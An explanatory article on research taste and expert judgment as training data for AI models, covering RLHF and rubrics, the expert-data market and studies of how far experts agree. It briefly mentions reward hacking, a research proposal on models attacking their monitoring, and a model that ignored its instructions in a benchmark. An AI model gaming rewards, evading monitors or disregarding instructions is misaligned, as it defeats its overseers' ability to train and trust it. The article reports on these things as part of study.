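# Frontier expert knowledge and research taste as scarce training data for AI

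## What is research taste, and how does a judgment become training data?

Research taste is researchers' term for the ability to choose problems worth solving, design informative experiments and interpret the results correctly. It matters to companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because they train their models partly on human judgments. People compare answers that a model has written and mark the better one, and the developer uses these choices to train the model further. Difficult subjects require specialists, whom expert-data companies recruit. At the edge of a field, only a handful of people may be able to judge the answers well.

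A small decision shows what such a person contributes. Suppose a researcher has to train a small language model on 500 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The final test counts all nine languages equally, but the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. In one experiment, the researcher could give every language an equal share, about 55 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. In another, they could first remove the spam, menus and machine translations and accept a smaller share of Zulu. They have 40 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU) and cannot try everything. The setting comes from a sample task in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of experimental judgment in AI models.

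The same sort of choice requires far more resources at an AI company. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, Lambert (2025) puts a single test run in some current research at 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. The upper figure is equivalent to running about 600 GPUs for a week.

Frontier expert knowledge is what only a few specialists know or can judge, including knowledge never written down and judgment on questions that are still open. For example, someone who has trained multilingual models may have a fair idea of how many times a model can train on a small body of text before the repetition stops helping. They may have learned this from a failed run that nobody wrote up.

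### The parts of research taste

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, gave a famous talk on why so few scientists make significant contributions. In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) argued that a problem is important when you have "a reasonable attack" on it, not because solving it would have large consequences. Inventing time travel, teleportation or antigravity would win any prize, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody knew how to start. By this definition, a new method can make a problem important overnight. Hamming said that great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when they find a new idea for attacking one. His definition also ties taste closely to expert knowledge, since only a person who knows the available methods can tell whether an attack exists.

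Hamming told stories about people who got this wrong. At lunch he asked a table of chemists what the important problems in their field were, then which of those they were working on, and finally why they were at Bell Labs if their work was unimportant and would lead to nothing important. One of the chemists, Dave McCall, thought about the question all summer and later became head of the department. Hamming never heard the others' names in science again. He also repeated a second-hand story, which he could not vouch for, about a physics group at Berkeley that had data showing nuclear fission but put off analysing it because they were building more equipment.

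The stories are weak evidence, since Hamming picked them to suit his argument and McCall, by his own account, did not change his research. But they illustrate two different ways of failing. The chemists, if Hamming was right about them, had chosen poor problems. The Berkeley group had an excellent problem and the data, but never read the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn divide taste in much the same way, into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Their test measures only experimental taste, which is what remains once someone else has supplied the problem. Other researchers define taste differently. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) distinguish strategic taste (choosing what to pursue) from tactical taste (deciding how to pursue it). They count noticing a promising anomaly as strategic, even though anomalies usually turn up during an experiment. *IdeaTaste*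 (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of what to read. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, which they define through citations. Their definition excludes the ability to run an experiment well.

These differences matter when someone reports that a model has or lacks research taste. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A good score on study design is therefore weak evidence that a model chooses good questions.

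### Three kinds of judgment

Judgments also differ in what could show them to be wrong. Some concern questions with known answers, such as the fiftieth Fibonacci number, which is 12,586,269,025. Anyone with the answer key can grade a response to such a question, so an expert is needed at most once, to write the key.

Other questions have no known answer, but an answer is easy to check once somebody finds it. A proof-checking program can confirm a proof of a conjecture that no human has managed to prove. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a more everyday case, in which the company asks each of its new Claude models to make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Nobody knows the fastest possible version, but timing the code and running the checks is enough to rank any two attempts.

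Other judgments are about what is worth doing, such as whether a conjecture deserves a year of someone's life or whether faster code was the right goal. These judgments have no answer key or checker. When Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a test in which models choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals, they had to use experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers.

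One decision can involve more than one of these. A researcher can find out which mixture of the nine languages gives the lower error by running both. Testing whether the result would hold for a model a thousand times larger is also possible, but few could afford it. Whether the question deserved the 40 hours is a judgment about what is worth doing, and no experiment can settle it. A researcher who runs only one of the two experiments also doesn't find out whether the other would have taught more.

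### From a comparison to a trained model

A training signal is any information used during training to show which of a model's outputs were better. The classic way to produce one from human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert describes in three steps.

The developer starts with a model that can already respond to a user's questions. People then compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Comparing two responses is easier than scoring one out of ten, especially for research ideas. Tong and colleagues point out that no universal standard exists for scoring a single idea, but that most people can say which of two they prefer.

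Next the developer trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a response. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, links those numbers to the choices people made. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log P over all recorded choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

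The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves those choices unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. This is awkward for research decisions, because a comparison can record that an expert preferred one experiment to the other, but not that the expert thought neither was worth running.

In the last step, the model writes several responses to each of many new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the language model. In Tong and colleagues' version, the algorithm takes each group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the wording of the best response more likely and that of the worst less likely, while a penalty keeps the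 model from drifting too far from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, and a model that optimises too hard against it ends up producing poor answers that score highly.

A reward model is attractive because, once trained, it can score any number of responses that no expert has read. It will also repeat the experts' mistakes just as often.

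### Verifiable rewards and rubrics

For questions with known or checkable answers, a developer can replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which is a score computed by a mechanical check. A program compares the final number with the answer key, or runs the code against unit tests (small automatic checks that it does what it should), and gives a score of one or zero. Lambert credits DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with making the method popular. R1 needed only 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for the initial training of its underlying model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) states that the method requires a verifiable truth to check against.

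Rubrics are meant to get past that limit. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria, and a model usually grades by answering yes or no to each one. Suppose an expert writes four criteria for a plan to run the language experiment. Changing one thing at a time is worth 5, stating in advance what would count as failure 3, and brevity 1. Ignoring the risk that the model memorises the Zulu text is a fault with weight −2. Under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a plan's score is the sum of the weights for the desired properties it has and the faults it avoids, divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs in both sums. A brief plan that changes one thing at a time and deals with memorisation, but doesn't state what would count as failure, scores (5 + 1 + 2) / 11, or 0.73.

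Each yes or no is still an opinion, even though the resulting number looks objective. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts. It labels both "exactly five distinct artifacts" and conveying a sense of intrigue as hard rules, though a program could check only the first.

Rubrics also shift the expert's paid work from grading answers to choosing the criteria. An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, with an average of about seven expert-curated criteria each. Four-fifths of the prompts were for training, and using a model to apply the criteria cost roughly 12 US dollars for 50 training steps. When grading is that cheap, the scarce skill is knowing which criteria to include. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had models write the criteria too, 7 to 20 per question in medicine and science, because human-written rubrics were hard to find. However,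 the models worked from reference answers, which do not exist for questions that nobody has answered.

### Four sources of signal

The same training process can use labels from annotators, experts, other models or automatic checks. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the choice of source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. For research judgment, there are four main candidate sources.

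The most obvious source is expert opinion. A developer could ask people who have trained multilingual models which of the two language experiments they would run. Another source is records of past research. The developer could look up what happened to earlier projects that reused scarce text, or could pair papers from the same field and year, as Tong and colleagues did, and treat the one with clearly more citations as the better idea. New experiments give the most direct answer, since the developer runs both options, perhaps at a small scale, and keeps the result as an outcome label, a record of what happened when somebody tried the idea. The last source is AI feedback, in which a model judges the options. In one version, Constitutional AI, as Lambert describes it, a model receives a prompt, some written principles and two responses, and picks the response that is better and closer to the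 principles.

In practice they mix. A rubric that experts write and a model applies is part expert opinion and part AI feedback, and a citation count is an old record of many experts' opinions.

### Why frontier judgment could be scarce

The most obvious reason this data is scarce is that few people have research taste. Tong and colleagues argue that taste takes long research experience to develop, and that as each field's knowledge grows, even experienced researchers can competently judge only a few specialisms. A company that wants three independent opinions on a narrow question may not find three people qualified to give them.

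Much of what those people know is also missing from the literature. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) reports a researcher's remark that the big-picture goals behind people's work are "almost never written in papers". Failures are missing too. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their test draws on published papers and covers only experiments that succeeded, so it probably cannot show whether a model can predict when something will not work.

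Testing a research idea often takes months, Olah writes, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of real feedback a year. Olah suggests writing down a list of ideas and having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10. The mentor then acts much like a reward model, providing a quick, noisy substitute for a result that would take too long to arrive, though Olah acknowledges that the ratings are worse than trying the idea. The speed of feedback also depends on which part of taste is being tested. A researcher can discover that an experiment was badly designed within hours, but may not learn for years that the problem was badly chosen.

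Secrecy also makes frontier judgment scarce for academics and smaller developers. Lambert describes leading research as "often hidden within large technology companies", and Mahajan and colleagues, working outside those companies, found that the best they could do was talk to a few people inside. Secrecy is much less of an obstacle for a large AI company, which can keep records of its own failed runs and employs the people who ran them. Slow outcomes are an obstacle for everyone, since a two-year project proposed by a model still takes two years.

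People disagree about whether this makes human experts indispensable. Some hold that frontier judgment exists only in the heads of experienced people and can reach models no faster than those people can pass it on. Others expect models to learn it from records, experiments and their own grading. In that case, research taste would be what Anthropic suggests it might be, "just another AI capability" that models lack for a while and then acquire.

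## What do AI companies buy from experts, and does the spending show scarcity?

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training material that human experts write and check. This suggests that models can't yet learn the same judgment from records, experiments and their own grading. Whether the spending also shows that expert judgment is scarce depends on what the companies are buying, because some experts, such as good contract lawyers, are plentiful.

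### The work

For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. One, a former journalist with the pseudonym Katya, joined a project at Mercor, one of the largest expert-data companies. Hundreds of people there invented prompts that someone might give a chatbot, wrote the ideal response to each, and turned that response into a rubric. Each task took several hours, and nobody told Katya whose model she was training.

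Other contractors grade the rubrics or use them to grade chatbot answers. Some write a "reasoning trace", which describes, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, every step they took towards the ideal answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares rubric writing to designing the bar exam.

AI companies often want only prompts that their current model gets wrong, called stumpers. Training rewards an attempt only if it scores above the average of the model's attempts at the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, heard that developers want a model to succeed on a new task at least 2 to 3% of the time, and may discard the task once the model succeeds about 70% of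 the time. So an expert's questions are worth paying for only while the model still gets many of them wrong.

The most elaborate projects, which Mercor calls world-building, simulate a whole office. A team of lawyers, bankers or consultants gets email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and role-plays a real team in its profession. One group produced documents for a fictional mining company that was considering a move into data centres. A second team then used the slide decks, meeting notes and forecasts to write problems that a model working in that office would fail to solve. One worker saw a reference to "Management Consulting World No. 133", so there may be hundreds of these worlds.

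Developers also buy reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are software in which a model acts and an automatic grader scores the result. In one example from Barber and Denain, the model uses an imitation Bloomberg terminal to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, and the grader compares its figures with the correct ones. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Tasks for the model to perform inside the environment mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each. Engineers build the software, but one founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge matters more than machine-learning skill for writing the tasks.

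The industry started with cheap labelling. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor says that buyers began to replace low-skilled crowds with software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers as 2024 approached. Dzieza says they switched because training on general-purpose grading had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception because code could be checked automatically. AI companies therefore set out to create similar tests for other professions, and needed professionals to write them.

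AI companies still buy cheap work too. Dzieza spoke to a former tutor who marked, to the millisecond, when people in audio clips started and stopped talking, and to an illustrator who, along with roughly 5,000 others, tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor ran the Instagram project, so Mercor's revenue includes more than spending on professionals.

### Revenue and pay

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers. The revenue figures include the money Mercor passes on to contractors. In November its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced a $750 million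 funding round that valued the company at $20 billion (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody, 2026).

Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has grown even faster. Its AI training business reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue in 2026, up from $550 million in January and from $5 million to $10 million a year earlier, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. (Annualised revenue is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, so it runs ahead of what a growing company has actually earned.)

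Scale AI dominated the earlier market. SemiAnalysis puts its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, still its latest confirmed valuation in December 2026, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Scale has since turned towards business and government customers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it laid off dozens of people from the team that works with leading AI developers. The layoffs are weak evidence that demand for experts is falling, since Meta's competitors have an obvious reason to buy from another supplier.

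Investors are betting that demand will last. Snorkel AI, another supplier, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). A Chinese company reached a $1 billion valuation with only $30 million in orders (Osawa, *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*). A valuation of more than 30 times orders reflects a forecast of demand and is weak evidence of what developers need now.

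Pay varies widely. Advisor Perspectives puts the top rate at $1,000 an hour. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. Recruiters also offered $170 for what appears to be condensed-matter physics. Katya first saw a copywriting job at $45. When the Instagram project ended, Mercor invited its workers to do the same job for $16.

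Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same financial documents. That comes to about $410 million for the first half of 2026, or $2.3 million a day. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reports a little over $1.5 million a day in late 2025.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56% by 2030. This suggests that experts are not the scarce ingredient, because scarce experts should be able to demand a growing share of what customers pay. The mix of products could explain some of the increase, since Mercor now sells environments as well as people's time. But Mercor would be unlikely to forecast a 56% margin if it expected to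 compete ever harder for a few irreplaceable people.

### Known practice or open questions?

None of these revenue figures separates payments for a tax memo from payments for a judgment about an unsolved problem in physics, so what developers buy has to be inferred from job adverts, interviews and tests. Most of it seems to be ordinary professional work.

Fortune (2026) describes Mercor's contractors grading financial memos and legal briefs. The people Barber and Denain consulted said the main areas of growth were coding and enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One said that mathematics "might be shrinking". This work is hard to do well, but thousands of people know what a good expense report or legal brief looks like.

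Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of where developers and researchers have focused. It matches 29 public AI tests to 923 occupations and counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks appears in five or more test questions.

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
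| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

The map counts public tests, while most training data is private, and an occupation can count as covered even if no question tests its frontier. The map also may not reflect spending, since its figure for healthcare is low but doctors often appear in accounts of who these companies hire. It does match the interviews in showing far more attention to law, finance and computing than to science.

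The advertised rates also show that a high hourly rate need not mean rare knowledge. Far fewer people can judge research in condensed-matter physics than can judge a civil rights brief, yet the physicist is not offered more than the lawyer. This is probably because recruiters have to match what people could earn elsewhere, and lawyers can earn a lot, though two adverts cannot establish that explanation for the whole market.

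Buyers' quality checks also favour questions with known answers. When a model fails a task every time, the task may be impossible. Barber and Denain report that one founder checks for this by having another expert solve the task without seeing the answer. No expert can do that for an open research question. A developer could still buy opinions on which question to pursue, but could not check them this way.

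AI developers mostly don't buy judgment about AI research in this market. Barber and Denain found that developers were building more of their environments in-house, partly to keep their priorities secret and partly because they already employed experts in fields such as AI research. Some companies do pay outsiders for this work. Prime Intellect, for example, has offered bounties for environments that include AI research tasks, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. But suppliers' revenue may not reflect the scarcest judgments, because developers already employ the people who could make them.

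Meta has had its own employees label data on a large scale. Stan (2026) reports in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that the company drafted elite engineers for the work, which led to open revolt in a unit of 6,500 people. At the time, Meta owned almost half of Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Perhaps outside contractors could not supply what Meta wanted, though it may also have been saving money or protecting secrets.

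Unpublished knowledge can also reach developers through contractors. Some of Mercor's contractors also have regular jobs, and Foody has acknowledged that trade secrets could be compromised given how much they submit. A chemist who writes a rubric for a synthesis may include a trick that their employer never published, and the developer would then get frontier knowledge at an ordinary hourly rate.

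### What follows from rising spending?

The simplest argument for scarcity is that developers are buying more from experts as their models improve. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 ran at about 3.4 times its average rate for 2025. If models were close to replacing experts, developers should be buying less. Foody goes further and claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable.

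Total spending can rise while each skill becomes cheap. In the typical cycle Dzieza describes, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a supplier to recruit chemists. They work until they have enough material for a batch, and the project stops while the developer checks how much the data helped. The developer may then ask only for organic chemists, or move on to biology. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. The industry could grow for years by working through that list without ever needing expertise that only a handful of people have.

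One of Dzieza's interviewees, who had a master's degree in linguistics, saw the end of such a cycle. He had spent a year writing rubrics when, late in 2025, he found it harder to stump the models. Whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, the model found the right papers. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most, and everyone else on the project saw a similar drop. The project closed, and five months later he was still out of work.

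This is good evidence that expertise can lose its market value quickly. It is weaker evidence about frontier judgment, because his questions had answers in published papers. A model that can find every paper on a language may still be unable to identify which unanswered question about it is worth a year of fieldwork. He also could not see how his answers affected the model, so it may have improved for some other reason, such as better search tools.

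Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and essayist, instead takes the same spending as a sign that models learn inefficiently. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) uses one definition of intelligence, sample efficiency, which means how little data a learner needs to become competent in a new area. Patel doubts that models have improved much on this measure in recent years. In his view, developers have mainly widened and improved the data, and used more computation to do so. He says each skill takes "at least hundreds of human experts" to write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning, whereas a person who needed decades of courses from hundreds of professors to learn to polish a Word document would not be considered a quick learner. He expects the industry supplying this expert work to grow soon from billions of dollars a year in revenue to tens of billions.

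Patel's argument is about how models learn, and it implies that experts are scarce only at the frontier, where few people have a given skill. Experts aren't scarce if a developer can hire hundreds of them for every skill. But if a model needs hundreds of teachers for a skill that only a dozen people have, the developer can't hire enough of them at any price.

The number of experts that developers hire is at most an upper limit on the number they need. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Mercor's revenue from all model makers over six months was about $560 million. For a buyer with that much at stake in each training run, hiring 500 experts when 50 would have done most of the job is an inexpensive precaution. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* makes a similar case for paying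 more per task. Barber and Denain cite its estimate that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task, so a faulty task bought for $200 wastes far more than its price. The arithmetic is sound, although Mechanize sells such tasks and has an interest in the conclusion.

Simulated environments make the totals even harder to interpret. According to 茄子, some researchers believe environments could replace human feedback in some cases, while Mercor maintains that human experts are irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law. Mercor nevertheless bought Deeptune, a company that builds environments. Environments reduce the expert time a developer needs, because a task and its grader can be reused for thousands of attempts. But experts are still needed at the start, and usually again later. Barber and Denain's interviewees said their main worry about quality was reward hacking,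 in which a model scores well without doing the task. One said that a grader needs many rounds of revision to prevent it.

When Barber and Denain asked what limits production, one founder said that "Finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the hard part was managing them and checking their work. Another interviewee wondered how to tell whether contractors were just using a chatbot. A retail expert told Dzieza that she began using chatbots for her tasks after Mercor cut the target time from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She asked them how to write a prompt that they could not answer, and then asked another to make the result sound more human. Qualified people seem to be plentiful in her field, but it is harder for a buyer to get work that they can be sure those people did themselves.

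Low pay does not prove that expertise is abundant either. About half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, and confidentiality agreements stop contractors from describing their experience to the next employer. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence gives AI companies their "pricing power". With so few buyers, pay could stay low even for somewhat rare skills, but probably not for very rare ones, since a physicist with a unique specialty and a university post can turn down the work.

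Much of what outsiders know about demand comes from people with a stake in it. Foody runs Mercor, whose value depends on his claim. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, also writes that the need for expertise "compounds". It estimates an annual opportunity of more than $400 billion by assuming that AI feedback could capture 1% of a $40 trillion knowledge economy, but gives no reason for choosing 1%. Mercor's plans are more informative than its slogans. It expects model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from businesses that want agents trained in their own procedures. Models lack knowledge of such procedures, such as how a bank approves transactions, but this is hardly frontier research.

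The spending is therefore good evidence that developers still find human experts useful across a wide range of professional work, and that models cannot yet learn these skills without them at an acceptable cost. It is weak evidence about research taste, because little of the visible spending seems to go toward it.

### Would money or people run out first?

Suppose a developer wanted to buy research taste in bulk and asked experts to make 720,000 comparisons between research ideas, at 9.1 minutes each. (Both figures come from work on learning taste from past research, which a later section describes.) At $100 an hour, each comparison would cost about $15, and the whole set would take 109,200 hours and cost $10.9 million.

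The $10.9 million bill for experts is trivial next to Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which reaches that amount in about two and a half hours at its third-quarter rate. If every expert charged $1,000 an hour, the top rate in the market, the bill would rise to $109 million, or about one day of that spending.

A large supplier could also provide the hours easily if any professional would do. At $100 an hour, the $410 million that went to Mercor's contractors in the first half of 2026 would pay for 4.1 million hours, nearly 40 times as many as the developer needs. How hard the hours are to supply depends on how many people are qualified.

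| Qualified people | Hours each | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (Mercor's weekly workforce) | 3.6 | less than a day |
| 1,000 | 109 | about 3 |
| 200 | 546 | about 14 |
| 50 | 2,184 | about 55 |

With 50 qualified people, the project would take each of them more than a year of full-time work, and asking for three independent opinions on each pair would triple the hours. These would also be the people whose research the developer most wants done, so the main loss would be the research they gave up.

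That may overstate the shortage, because a developer would not ask for 720,000 comparisons in one narrow field. Spread over 100 specialties, the work comes to 1,092 hours in each, and a specialty with only 20 competent judges could finish it in about 55 hours per person. That is a lot to ask of a busy scientist, but possible. So the shortage is severe only if a model needs a very large number of examples from each specialty. If taste learned in one field carries over to another, a modest number of people in each may be enough.

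A nine-minute comparison also gives only an expert's opinion. To find out which option works, somebody has to try it, and a full expert run on one of the research tasks in TasteVal cost about $9,100, as much as 600 comparisons. The same $10.9 million would pay for 1,200 such runs. Paying for 720,000 runs would take $6.6 billion, which is still less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. But if each run took a working week of an expert's time, the total would be 28.8 million hours, or 14,400 people working for a year. There may not be that many people in the world who could do the work well, and those who could already have jobs.

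## How reliable is expert judgment at the frontier?

Paying for 720,000 expert comparisons makes sense only if experts can tell better research ideas from worse ones. A simple check is whether two experts shown the same pair of ideas choose the same one. When Baig and colleagues collected judgments from AI safety researchers to build TASTE, the researchers at first agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

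### How TASTE got from 53% to 77%

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship programme. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work backwards from each proposal to a question that might have prompted it, and then to write new proposals answering that question. After several rounds of filtering, they kept 45 questions with three proposals each. One of these proposals was to test whether a model gets better at attacking its monitoring system when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

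Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four to each question. Working alone, they scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (as good as a full-time safety researcher's) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, because partners might have agreed only because one gave in to the other.

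Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which across all judgments was 53% before it and 49% after. Agreement rose only where a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% rests on about 60 comparisons. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the conversations probably added something. With overall agreement near 50%, most of the judgments were almost no help in predicting what another expert would prefer, though the researchers could partly tell which of their own judgments were better.

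A model sorted 129 of the disagreements by cause, using transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of them, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts that an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In another 21%, they disagreed about how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility, which experiments can't settle.

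For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of cases. This is an estimate because most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. They also give a more conventional figure of 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. The 77% also depends on which pairs they dropped to meet the ten-appearance limit, since random choices gave figures from 70% to 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model that does well on TASTE has partly learned to predict that person's judgments.

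Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026, and few did well. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so most of the scores are consistent with guessing and the ranking means little.

Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer. It also favoured whichever proposal best answered the question, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% when it could see the questions, not far below the researchers' 76%. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, it scored 31%, and hiding the question raised this to 47%. Some of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers therefore comes from a failure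 to follow instructions, which is probably easier to fix than poor taste.

Readers objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models could not. One of the test's developers accepted that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but argued that a good reasoning model should be able to use extra thinking time instead. Another objection was that neither the researchers nor the models had put in much effort. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 wrote at most a few thousand tokens and could not search the web.

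More careful judging might not help much, although ten minutes is very little time to assess a four-month project. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues picked the two proposals they considered best from 40 written by AI and entered them in a real selection round for the fellowship. The selectors, who did not know a model had written the two proposals, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

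### Two committees, one paper

Experts often disagree even about finished papers, which should be easier to judge than proposals because they already have results. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have differed on 35%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The result was similar in 2014, when the committees differed on 43 of 166 papers.

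The two committees made the same decision on 77% of papers, but they would have agreed on 65% by chance because both rejected most papers. Their agreement is therefore weaker than the final agreement in TASTE, though the two figures may look comparable.

The committees disagreed most about the best papers. One set of committees picked 29 papers for a talk or a special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is discouraging for developers who want to train a model on research taste, because they care more about recognising outstanding ideas than acceptable ones.

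Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed some of the senior reviewers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the reviewers called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they said the other committee had been right. Authors may also have slightly distorted the experiment by defending their paper more carefully to the committee that already liked it.

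### Agreement and correctness

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 conference, which they had organised, and split each review score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score reviewer j gave paper i, $f_i$ is the part that all the paper's reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer j is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. When Cortes and Lawrence fitted the model to about 6,000 scores, the variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. About half of the variation that remained after correcting for generosity was therefore personal opinion.

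Adding reviewers reduces this random error. If the personal opinions are independent, their average has a variance of 1.27 divided by the number of reviewers, which is 0.42 for three reviewers and 0.13 for ten. But adding reviewers doesn't change $f_i$. Cortes and Lawrence call $f_i$ the paper's objective quality, but the model can only identify it as whatever the reviewers have in common, including any mistake they all make. In their example, two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

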